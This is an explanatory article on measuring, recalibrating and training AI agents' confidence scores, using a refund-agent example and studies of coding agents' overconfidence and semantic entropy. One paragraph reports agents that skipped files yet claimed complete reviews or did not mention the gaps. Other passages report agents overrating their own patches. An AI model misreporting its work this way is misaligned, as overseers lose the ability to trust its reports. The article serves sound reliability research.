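# Confidence scores for AI agents: measuring uncertainty, explaining it and tracing it to source data

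## What a confidence score is and how it is tested

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that indicates how likely an AI system's output is to be correct. Weather forecasters have long published similar numbers ("70% chance of rain"), and much of the mathematics for checking them comes from forecasting. Confidence scores have been used with AI agents only more recently. An agent is a language model, the type of program behind chatbots, that works through a task in several steps and calls tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment system.

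A customer writes to an AI agent that handles refunds for an online shop, saying that a jacket arrived torn and asking for the money back. The agent looks up the order, reads the refund policy, instructs the payment system to return €80 and writes a reply. Each of these actions, together with whatever the tool returned, is a step. The complete attempt, from the customer's message to the reply, is a run. The simplest scheme records a run as 1 if the right customer got the right amount and 0 if not. A confidence score can refer to a step, an answer or the whole run.

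The shop can use a score to decide whether to accept the result and let the payment go out unchecked, send the case to an employee for review, have the agent ask the customer a question, or stop the run before the payment. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe accepting coding agents' high-scoring solutions directly and sending low-scoring ones to human reviewers, which becomes dangerous if the scores are poor. Asking matters more in conversation. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, give the example of a flight-booking agent that must either finalise a reservation or ask about dates, budget or layovers. The answers remove some of the doubt, so a good score should change during a run.

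A confidence score is useful only if it means what it appears to mean. Checking this requires a set of runs whose outcomes someone has established independently, and a measure of how well the scores agree with those outcomes.

### Calibration, discrimination and the three usual measures

Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $c$ for the score and $Y$ for the outcome,

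$$P(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p \quad \text{for every score } p.$$

Discrimination is how well the scores rank successful runs above failed ones. Only the order of the scores matters, so an agent that gives 0.02 to every successful run and 0.01 to every failed run discriminates perfectly, even though 0.02 is far too low a probability for runs that all succeeded.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the runs into bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). In each bin, take the gap between the average score and the share of runs that succeeded. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the runs:

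$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of runs in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of runs, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the success rate in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is the average score in the bin. Zero is the best value.

For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Its meaning is simpler than its name. Pick one successful run $i$ and one failed run $j$ at random; AUROC is the probability that the successful run has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

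$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(c_i>c_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(c_i=c_j), \quad \text{where } Y_i=1,\ Y_j=0.$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-Y_i)^2$$

Suppose the refund agent completes 100 difficult runs and 35 succeed. The table compares four ways of scoring them.

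| Scores for the 100 runs | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 for every run | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2275 |
| 0.73 for every run | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.372 |
| 0.80 for 40 runs (32 succeed), 0.05 for the other 60 (3 succeed) | 0 | 0.896 | 0.0925 |
| 0.95 for the same 40 runs, 0.70 for the same 60 | 0.45 | 0.896 | 0.355 |

If every run gets a score of 0.35, all the runs fall into one bin, where the average score and the success rate are both 0.35, so the ECE is zero. Every comparison between a success and a failure is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Each success adds $0.65^2=0.4225$ to the Brier sum and each failure adds $0.35^2=0.1225$, for an average of 0.2275. The score is perfectly calibrated but can't help decide which refunds to send out, because it is the same for all of them. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a constant score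 equal to the average success rate is always calibrated.

Giving every run a score of 0.73 also fails to separate successful runs from failed ones, and it overstates the chance of success by 0.38. That gap comes from a test by Kaddour and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2-Codex judged its own solutions to 100 programming tasks. The model put the chance of success at 73% on average, but 35% of the solutions succeeded.

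Why have the Brier score at all, if ECE covers calibration and AUROC covers ranking? Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, point to a gap in each. Any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, however badly it distorts the probabilities. ECE, for its part, is zero for any score that is right on average within every bin, whether or not it separates success from failure. The Brier score responds to both faults. If the true chance of success is $q$ and the agent reports $c$, the expected contribution of that run is

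$$q(1-c)^2+(1-q)c^2=(c-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The reported confidence $c$ does not affect $q(1-q)$, and $(c-q)^2$ is zero only when $c=q$. An agent therefore gets its best expected result only by reporting the true chance. Statisticians call such a measure strictly proper.

The Brier score can be split into parts, shown here with the table's numbers. A constant score at the base rate gives $0.35\times0.65=0.2275$. Miscalibration adds to this value, so a constant score of 0.73 gives $0.2275+0.38^2=0.372$. Separation subtracts from it. Dividing the runs into a group of 40 with 80% success and a group of 60 with 5% subtracts 0.135, which leaves 0.0925. Inflating the two groups' scores to 0.95 and 0.70 keeps the same separation but adds 0.2625 for miscalibration.

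This is also why the Brier score should not be used alone. The constant 0.73 scores nearly the same as the inflated pair (0.372 and 0.355), even though it contains no information about which runs failed and the pair contains a good deal. Brier scores can also mislead when compared across tasks. On a task where 95% of runs succeed, assigning every run a confidence of 0.95 gives a Brier score of 0.0475 without distinguishing successful runs from failed ones.

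Lin and colleagues note that ECE depends on the number of bins and on whether the bins have equal width or equal numbers of cases, and that these choices can reverse the ranking of two methods. ECE also tends to be too high in small samples. A difference of 0.02 between two agents on a hundred runs is very weak evidence that one is better calibrated than the other.

### Recalibration

Someone who knows that the refund agent's scores run high can correct for it. Recalibration means adjusting the scores afterwards with a function fitted on cases whose outcomes are known. The model itself stays as it is. The most common function is Platt scaling, which Guo and colleagues write as

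$$\hat q=\sigma(az+b), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $z=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$ is the original score $c$ on the log-odds scale, and fitting means finding the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the known outcomes most probable.

For the inflated pair in the table, $a\approx2.07$ and $b\approx-4.69$ turn 0.95 into 0.80 and 0.70 into 0.05. The ECE falls from 0.45 to zero and the Brier score from 0.355 to 0.0925. The best any fit can do with the constant 0.73 is turn it into a constant 0.35. The ECE again falls to zero, but the shop still cannot tell which refunds are wrong, because recalibration can only bring out information already in the scores. As long as $a$ is positive, scaling keeps the runs in the same order, so AUROC does not change.

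Measurements on real systems agree with the algebra. In an experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, Platt scaling lowered the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.01, but its AUROC was 0.58, little better than chance. Lin and colleagues had an agent answer 300 questions with a search tool and state at every step how likely its final answer was to be correct. A fitted correction lowered the calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028, while AUROC went from 0.591 to 0.588. (The uncertainty interval for the corrected error ran from 0.017 to 0.133, so the improvement is less certain than it looks.) In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling changed the AUROC of each evaluated system by at most 0.003, and only because different parts of the data had received different fits.

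The choice of function matters. Temperature scaling, a popular simplification, keeps $a$ and drops $b$. It therefore keeps any score above one half above one half, whatever the data, and could never lower 0.73 to 0.35. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Gemma3-1B had an ECE of 0.687 on one question set. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030. The paper also reports results for isotonic regression, which fits a step function instead of a smooth curve. Its calibration error was about as low as Platt scaling's, but it reduced the average number of distinct scores from 20.2 to 5.3. That leaves fewer places to set a cutoff, the score above which a result goes through without review.

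All of these methods need cases with known outcomes that resemble the cases that come later. A small number can be enough. In *Pinocchio* (2026), recalibrating with about 100 labelled examples cut the calibration error on unfamiliar subject areas from 0.271 to 0.050. But the scores had also become worse at ranking answers in those areas, and recalibration did not fix this. A shop that fits its correction on clothing refunds and then starts selling electronics may find that its scores become both less calibrated and worse at ranking.

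### Why the probability of the words is not the probability of being right

Language models already produce probabilities, which makes it tempting to use them as confidence scores. A model generates text in small units called tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying along the text gives the probability of the whole sequence:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

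*Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains that a language model's probabilities form a distribution over strings of words. A confidence score is a statement about the world, and there are two reasons why the probability of a string is a poor substitute for it.

One problem is that many strings have the same meaning. Lin and colleagues use the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". If a model gives these probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, no single string reaches 0.5, although the three mean the same thing and their probabilities add up to 0.9. Length makes this worse. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.12 as a whole, and a wordier version has an even lower one. The experiments on repeated answers to factual questions get around this problem by comparing several answers by meaning.

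The other reason is that likely text can be false. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states that high probability means "typical, not correct". For example, "Your refund has been issued" is a very typical way to end a refund conversation, even when the payment system has returned an error. Training alone does not solve this problem. Models first learn to predict the next token and then, in most cases, to produce answers that people prefer. According to *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), neither stage requires the probability of an answer to match how often it is right.

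These probabilities can still be useful. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Lin and colleagues, found that sufficiently large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions with suitable prompting. The answer to such a question is a single letter, so the model cannot word the same answer in different ways. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports that, with the same model, dataset and settings, answers with a higher sequence probability are often more likely to be correct. This relation was unreliable when the comparison was between different responses to the same prompt or between different methods of generating text.

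The signal is even weaker for agents. Oh and colleagues tested it on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 in retail and telecom settings. They averaged the negative log-probability of the agent's output over each run and used this average to predict failure, with an AUROC between 0.469 and 0.645. Self-reported confidence, a probability that the model outputs when prompted for one, did only slightly better, at 0.523 to 0.685.

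### Five sources of uncertainty

An agent can be wrong for different reasons. Lin and colleagues distinguish five sources of uncertainty, each of which needs a different response.

The request may be ambiguous. The customer bought two jackets and wrote "the jacket". Nothing in the model or the shop's files shows which one they meant, so the agent should ask. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as when the agent does not know whether the shop refunds sale items after 30 days. In that case, it should look up the policy and, if the policy doesn't cover this, defer to an employee.

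Agents face sources of uncertainty that a chatbot answering a single question hardly has. Their tools and data can be unreliable. If the shop's database lists the parcel as delivered while the carrier lists it as in transit, the agent should query again or consult another source. The agent's own model may not measure this kind of uncertainty well. Oh and colleagues found that the agent's model assigned markedly different probabilities to the customer's messages than did the separate model playing the customer.

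Errors can also carry forward within a run. If the agent copies the wrong order number in its second step, every later step may be correct and still concern the wrong order. The agent then has to go back and replan from the mistake, because more care in the later steps won't fix it. Such links between steps also make it hard to combine step scores into a score for the run. Finally, an agent may rely on claims from other agents. If a fraud-checking agent reports that it has confirmed the customer's identity, any uncertainty in that report carries over to the refund agent's work, often without the refund agent seeing where it came from. The claim needs independent verification, which a vote among several agents may not provide, because agents with the same training can repeat the same error.

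An agent could give a score of 0.6 in any of these situations, but each one needs a different response. Searching the policy won't tell the agent which jacket the customer meant, and asking the customer about the shop's rules on sale items may not help because the customer may not know them.

The loss of information has an exact form for ambiguity and missing knowledge. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a certainty has 0. Imagine several versions of a model, all equally compatible with the training data, and write $\theta$ for the version and $y$ for the answer to a question $x$. Then

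$$\underbrace{H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\bigr)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\bigr]}_{\text{ambiguity}}+\underbrace{I(y;\theta\mid x)}_{\text{disagreement between versions}}$$

On the question of which jacket, two versions of the model both give 50% to each option, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it ambiguity. On whether the shop refunds sale items, one version is certain that it does and the other is certain that it does not. The average is again 50% and the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is missing knowledge. A score computed from the average is 0.5 in both cases. A shop that runs only one version of the model cannot calculate the disagreement. Lin and colleagues observe that treating a single model as the only possible one sets the disagreement term to zero, which counts missing knowledge as ambiguity.

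A single confidence score is enough for some decisions. If an agent can only accept a refund or hand it to an employee at a fixed cost, it can decide using a calibrated probability of success alone. It needs more information when it can also ask, look something up, check again or go back, or when some mistakes are harder to undo than others. Even if two actions have the same score, the shop may lose €80 if the agent sends it to the wrong account, but only a few seconds if the agent opens the wrong order record.

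## Asking coding agents for their chance of success

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the agent for one. Self-reported confidence doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities or repeated attempts, and it works for output of any length. Programming is a good domain for checking how accurate these scores are, because automated tests can establish whether a change to a program works.

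Kaddour and colleagues ran such a check in February 2026, which included the test of GPT-5.2-Codex mentioned earlier. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of problems from real software projects. Each task describes a fault or a missing feature. The agent has to write a patch, a set of edits to the project's code, and tests then check whether the patch solves the problem. The tasks are fairly large, averaging 107 changed lines across 4.1 files, and a run could take about 15 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 27%.

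### Four ways of asking

A second agent, running on the same model as the agent that wrote the patch, made the estimates. If a stronger model had made them, it would have been hard to tell whether better estimates came from more information or more ability. The estimating agent could read files and search the project's history, but could not change anything or run the tests.

Kaddour and colleagues asked the agent for a probability of success in four ways. Before the work, they gave it only the task description and the existing code. During the work, they gave it the run so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. After the work, they gave it the finished patch, already applied to the code. The fourth way used the same patch, but they told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, checking for unusual inputs and gaps in the solution.

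The table leaves out the estimates made during the run. The 95% intervals in brackets show how much an AUROC could vary with the choice of tasks. Kaddour and colleagues give no interval for two of the Gemini results.

| Model (tasks solved) | When asked | Average score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 [0.50, 0.75] |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 [0.46, 0.70] |
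| | After, bug hunt | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 [0.42, 0.68] |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After, bug hunt | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 [0.43, 0.70] |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 [0.49, 0.78] |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 [0.42, 0.67] |
| | After, bug hunt | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 [0.51, 0.76] |

Every average is at least 20 points too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of the predictions on failing tasks were 0.7 or above, while only 11% of those on successful tasks were below 0.3. A team that merged every patch scoring at least 0.7 would therefore merge most of the broken ones.

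A constant score does better on the Brier measure, where lower is better, than any of the three ways of asking in the table. Always answering with the model's own success rate would give about 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the best of the three ways of asking gives 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks. Both models scored GPT's patches higher, so they did not simply favour their own work. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. The scores were too high in all four pairings.

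All three models ranked the tasks slightly better, as measured by AUROC, before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards, although they had less information. This is at most weak evidence that the timing matters, because the intervals overlap almost completely and all three differences would be in this direction by chance one time in eight even if the timing made no difference.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws an agent's attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the task was to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk as getting the exact name of a Chromium setting right without outside documentation. After reading the patch, the reviewing agent called the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

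### Confidence during the run

An estimate made during the run could save money, because a failing run could be stopped early or handed to a person. This only works if confidence falls more in runs that will fail than in those that will succeed.

| Model | Average score at 25%, 50%, 75% of the run | AUROC at 25%, 50%, 75% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
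| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. But it fell in both successful and failed runs, and the average scores of the two groups stayed within 0.05 of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (by 0.46) than in failed ones (by 0.38), so a rule that stopped runs after a sharp drop would have stopped slightly more of the successful ones.

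These figures also show that a score's ECE can improve even when the score barely separates successful runs from failed ones. GPT's ECE was 0.19 at 75% of the run, better than the 0.30 from the bug hunt. Claude's was also 0.19 at the halfway point, against 0.24 from the bug hunt. But the AUROCs at those two points were 0.53 and 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. A score that starts far above the success rate and keeps falling will come close to that rate at some point, whatever the agent knows about the run.

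### What the bug hunt adds

One of the 100 tasks came from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue whose search results lacked a certain identifier. The patch added one line to request the identifier from the program's search engine. The ordinary reviewer found that the line matched the way the program handles other identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further and found that a later function that assembles the response for the user left out the new field, so the identifier would be missing even if the search engine returned it. This reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

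The instruction to look for bugs does not always help that much. Another patch failed because it lacked an interface method. The ordinary reviewer gave it a 92% chance of success, and the bug hunter gave it 85% after dismissing the issues it had raised as minor.

On average, the bug hunt lowered the scores of all three models and improved their calibration. But lowering every score improves calibration whenever the scores are far too high, even if the bug hunt adds no information about which patches fail. To test whether it does, Kaddour and colleagues subtracted the bug hunter's score from the ordinary reviewer's for each patch, then compared the average reduction on working and failing patches. If the bug hunt adds information, the reduction should be larger on the failing ones.

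GPT's scores fell by 0.11 on working patches and 0.12 on failing ones, which is practically the same. The bug hunt's ECE of 0.30 is also far worse than the 0.01 that Platt scaling achieved with the ordinary scores. Gemini's scores fell by 0.05 on working patches and 0.18 on failing ones, and Claude's fell by 0.08 and 0.16. These larger drops on failing patches look informative, and both models' AUROC rose as well, but with so few successes neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

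The comparison slightly understates the value of the bug hunt, because a team that has just started using an agent may have no known outcomes to recalibrate with. Such a team can still use the bug hunt, but it costs $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23 and leaves the scores 20 to 40 points too high.

### Can the true success rates be trusted?

A hundred tasks are enough to establish that the scores were much too high, but too few to determine which way of asking ranks best, especially for Gemini, which had only 22 successes. All the tasks were programming tasks, and all the estimating agents ran in a single scaffold, mini-swe-agent, the program that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results.

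OpenAI has since audited the 731 public tasks of the benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found serious flaws in 27.4% of them with an automated analysis and in 34.1% with human reviewers. Many tests required details that the task description didn't mention, so they rejected patches that worked. Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore be due to errors in the benchmark.

If 34 of the 100 tasks were broken, and the tests wrongly rejected a correct patch on every one of them, GPT's true success rate would be 69%, below its average score of 73% after the work. Gemini's would be 56%, against 77%, and Claude's would be 61%, the same as its average score. These rates are rough upper limits. The assumption behind them is extreme, because some of the models' patches for those tasks must have been wrong, but it means that the size of the gap between score and success rate is uncertain, most of all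 for Claude.

Wrong patches can also be graded as correct. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned version of the benchmark, repaired or retired 480 tasks. The defects included weak tests and descriptions that gave the tests away, both of which can cause this error. Faulty grades of either kind tend to pull AUROC towards 0.5. For example, a reviewer can't predict a result that depends on a detail nobody could have known.

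Frontier models have also improved. According to OpenAI, their pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and still puts its chance of success at 77% on average would look well calibrated, even without having become better at telling its good patches from its bad ones.

### Newer models and other tasks

Several studies have put similar questions to other models. None of them repeats the whole experiment, but most find the same overconfidence.

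*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before they started, from the task description alone. The tasks involved typing commands in a terminal. The measured success rates are more reliable here because each model attempted each task up to 32 times. On the easier of two benchmarks, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 percentage points, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, by 22 and 38. On the harder one, the overestimates were 15, 24 and 41 points. The models lowered their estimates for harder tasks, but not by enough.

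On one task, about a web service with login tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both put their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, so these estimates would not have helped a person choose between the models. Qwen3.5-9B's estimate was more useful on another task, where it estimated 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts. Even GLM-5.2's Brier score of 0.21 on the easier benchmark is slightly worse than the 0.20 it would get by always stating its average success rate.

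In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) also asked models in advance how likely they were to succeed at each of 1,140 short Python tasks. All the models overestimated their success, though most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success. Only Anthropic's Claude models showed a trend towards better ranking in newer versions.

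The newest evidence on estimates made after the work comes from a side experiment in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026). Agents had to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, then grade their own work from 0 to 100. The grade can be compared with the official score on hidden tests, but it is not a probability of success. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 graded themselves about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded itself too high, sometimes in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50.

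Claude Opus 5 was the exception and usually graded itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 for two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. This may be less of a change than it seems, because Opus 5 scored 96.8% on these tasks, which left almost no room to overestimate. When it did badly, its estimates were as far off as the other models'. On one especially hard program, the source code of PHP, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed around 70, and the real scores were 7 and 14.5.

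An agent can also give a misleading account of the work it did. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed in its final report that the review was complete or did not mention that it had left files unopened. A confidence score based on such a report relies on misleading evidence, so a reviewer should check the record of the run and the files.

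Overconfidence also appears when the question is phrased differently. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of having agents express uncertainty. With GPT-5.1, confidence exceeded the success rate for all three on all five benchmarks, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. More elaborate methods may also slightly lower the success rate, which averaged 28.6% across five models with the simplest method and 27.0% with the most elaborate.

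### Training models to state calibrated confidence

None of these models was specially trained to estimate its chance of success. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward, and that reward can take the model's stated confidence into account. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, training encourages the model to guess when it doesn't know, and admitting the guess earns nothing extra. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues (2025) in which the model gives an answer and a confidence score, and the reward depends on both.

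Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, extended the idea from single answers to whole runs. At every step, the agent states its chance of eventually completing the task. When the run ends, the outcome $Y$ (1 or 0) determines the calibration reward for each stated confidence $c$:

$$r = 1-(c-Y)^2.$$

This is the Brier score reversed so that higher is better, which means the agent gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. During training, the agent made six attempts at each task, and the method reinforced the steps whose rewards were above the group's average. In the main experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game.

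The ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the form of the reward. Hathidara acknowledges that much of this improvement comes from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Failed runs last longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. Training lowered the model's average confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. A constant confidence of 5.7% would have a Brier score of about 0.054, and the trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054.

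The ranking did improve, though, with AUROC over the first three steps of each run rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

Hathidara then separated two abilities that a single AUROC combines: recognising which tasks are too hard, and recognising which attempts at the same task are going wrong. Training improved the model's ability to recognise hard tasks. In one test of 64 tasks, the model gave exactly 50% at the first step of every task before training, but afterwards its first estimates ranked the tasks better than chance. Hathidara found no clear improvement in telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task, although only 15 to 20 tasks had both. In a second text game, TextWorld, training did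 help the model tell attempts apart in the first three steps, but the effect disappeared over the full run.

An agent trained this way could help decide at the start which tasks to hand to a person, but it would help much less in choosing between five finished attempts at one task. The evidence comes from models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

The results of reinforcement learning also depend on the scores the model gives beforehand. Training can only reward scores that the model produces, and a model that nearly always gives a score of 90% produces few others. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a stage before reinforcement learning in which the model learns from examples to use a broad range of calibrated scores. This improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement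 learning methods without reducing accuracy.

Most users can't retrain the model they use. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and gives it a record of its past results. After the agent finishes a task and states a confidence, the system finds the 50 past cases most similar in task and stated confidence, and calculates how many succeeded. For example, the agent might state 90% confidence when only 30 of those 50 cases succeeded, a rate of 60%. The agent also reads some of these cases, each with a short lesson it wrote after seeing the result, and states its confidence again. The final score is the average of the success rate and this second stated confidence.

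Unlike ordinary recalibration, this can change the order of the scores, because two tasks with the same stated confidence may have very different histories. On agent tasks, leaving out the 10% of cases with the lowest scores raised the success rate by up to 8.7 percentage points. The record has to come from tasks with known results, preferably ones attempted by the same model. Zhang and colleagues found that a record borrowed from another model usually worked almost as well, but failed where the two models made different mistakes.

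## Comparing repeated answers to factual questions

Another way to get a confidence score is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A model should keep giving the same answer if it has learned the fact, but its answers will often vary if it is guessing. This method does not require the model to judge its own work, which the coding agents did badly.

The answers have to agree in meaning, even if their wording differs. Semantic entropy is designed to measure this. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and it became widely known through a 2024 paper in *Nature*, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues.

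### How semantic entropy works

If someone asks a model five times when the Eiffel Tower was completed, the answers can differ because models normally generate text with some randomness. For example, three answers might give 1889 in different wordings, one might give 1887 and one might give 1890.

The next step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if, in the context of the question, each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. As replies to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing, although "Paris" entails nothing without the question. Farquhar and colleagues used a language model, GPT-3.5, to make these judgements. The five answers about the tower form groups of 3, 1 and 1.

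The last step is to calculate the entropy of the groups. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, then

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k.$$

For the tower, this gives

$$H=-0.6\log_2 0.6-2\times0.2\log_2 0.2\approx0.442+0.929=1.371\text{ bits}.$$

| Groups among five answers | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 5 (all agree) | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.722 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.371 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.522 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (all differ) | 2.322 |

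Higher entropy means less confidence. Converting 1.371 bits into a probability that 1889 is right requires a correction fitted on questions with known answers. The scale also depends on the number of answers. Ten answers that all differ give 3.32 bits, so a cutoff chosen for five answers does not suit ten. As rules of thumb for five answers, a developer writing on HackerNoon treats anything above 1 bit as unreliable and anything above 1.5 bits as a coin flip.

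The simpler version of this method counts the answers in each group. If the model's token probabilities are available, a second version adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well, which is useful because token probabilities are not available for many commercial models.

### The Nature study

Farquhar and colleagues were looking for one type of error, which they call confabulation, where an answer is both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used to generate it. In their example, a model answering the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave G12D.

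The researchers tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google search queries and school mathematics. Each set had 400 test questions. For each question, they generated ten answers to calculate the entropy, and one more with very little randomness, which they marked as right or wrong. They left out the background passages that came with some of the questions, because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study.

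Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated from the wording, without grouping answers by meaning, scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its main answer was true, after showing it the alternatives it had generated, scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687, and did even worse on types of question it wasn't trained on.

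The method has to be adapted for longer texts, because two biographies of the same person can differ simply by covering different things. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they generated questions it could answer, asked each question three more times and compared the new answers with the claim. This again ranked claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were true, although asking did slightly better once the system discarded the most doubtful 20% of claims.

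Grouping can also separate answers that do not conflict. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged a confabulation. The difference in detail matters for some purposes but not others.

### Why models guess

Semantic entropy would be less useful if language models output "I don't know" whenever they lacked the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, gives a two-part explanation of why they often don't.

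Some errors come from the initial training on text. A person's name or occupation doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so a model that always guesses will score higher than one with the same knowledge that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight well-known tests that give no credit for expressing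 uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench.

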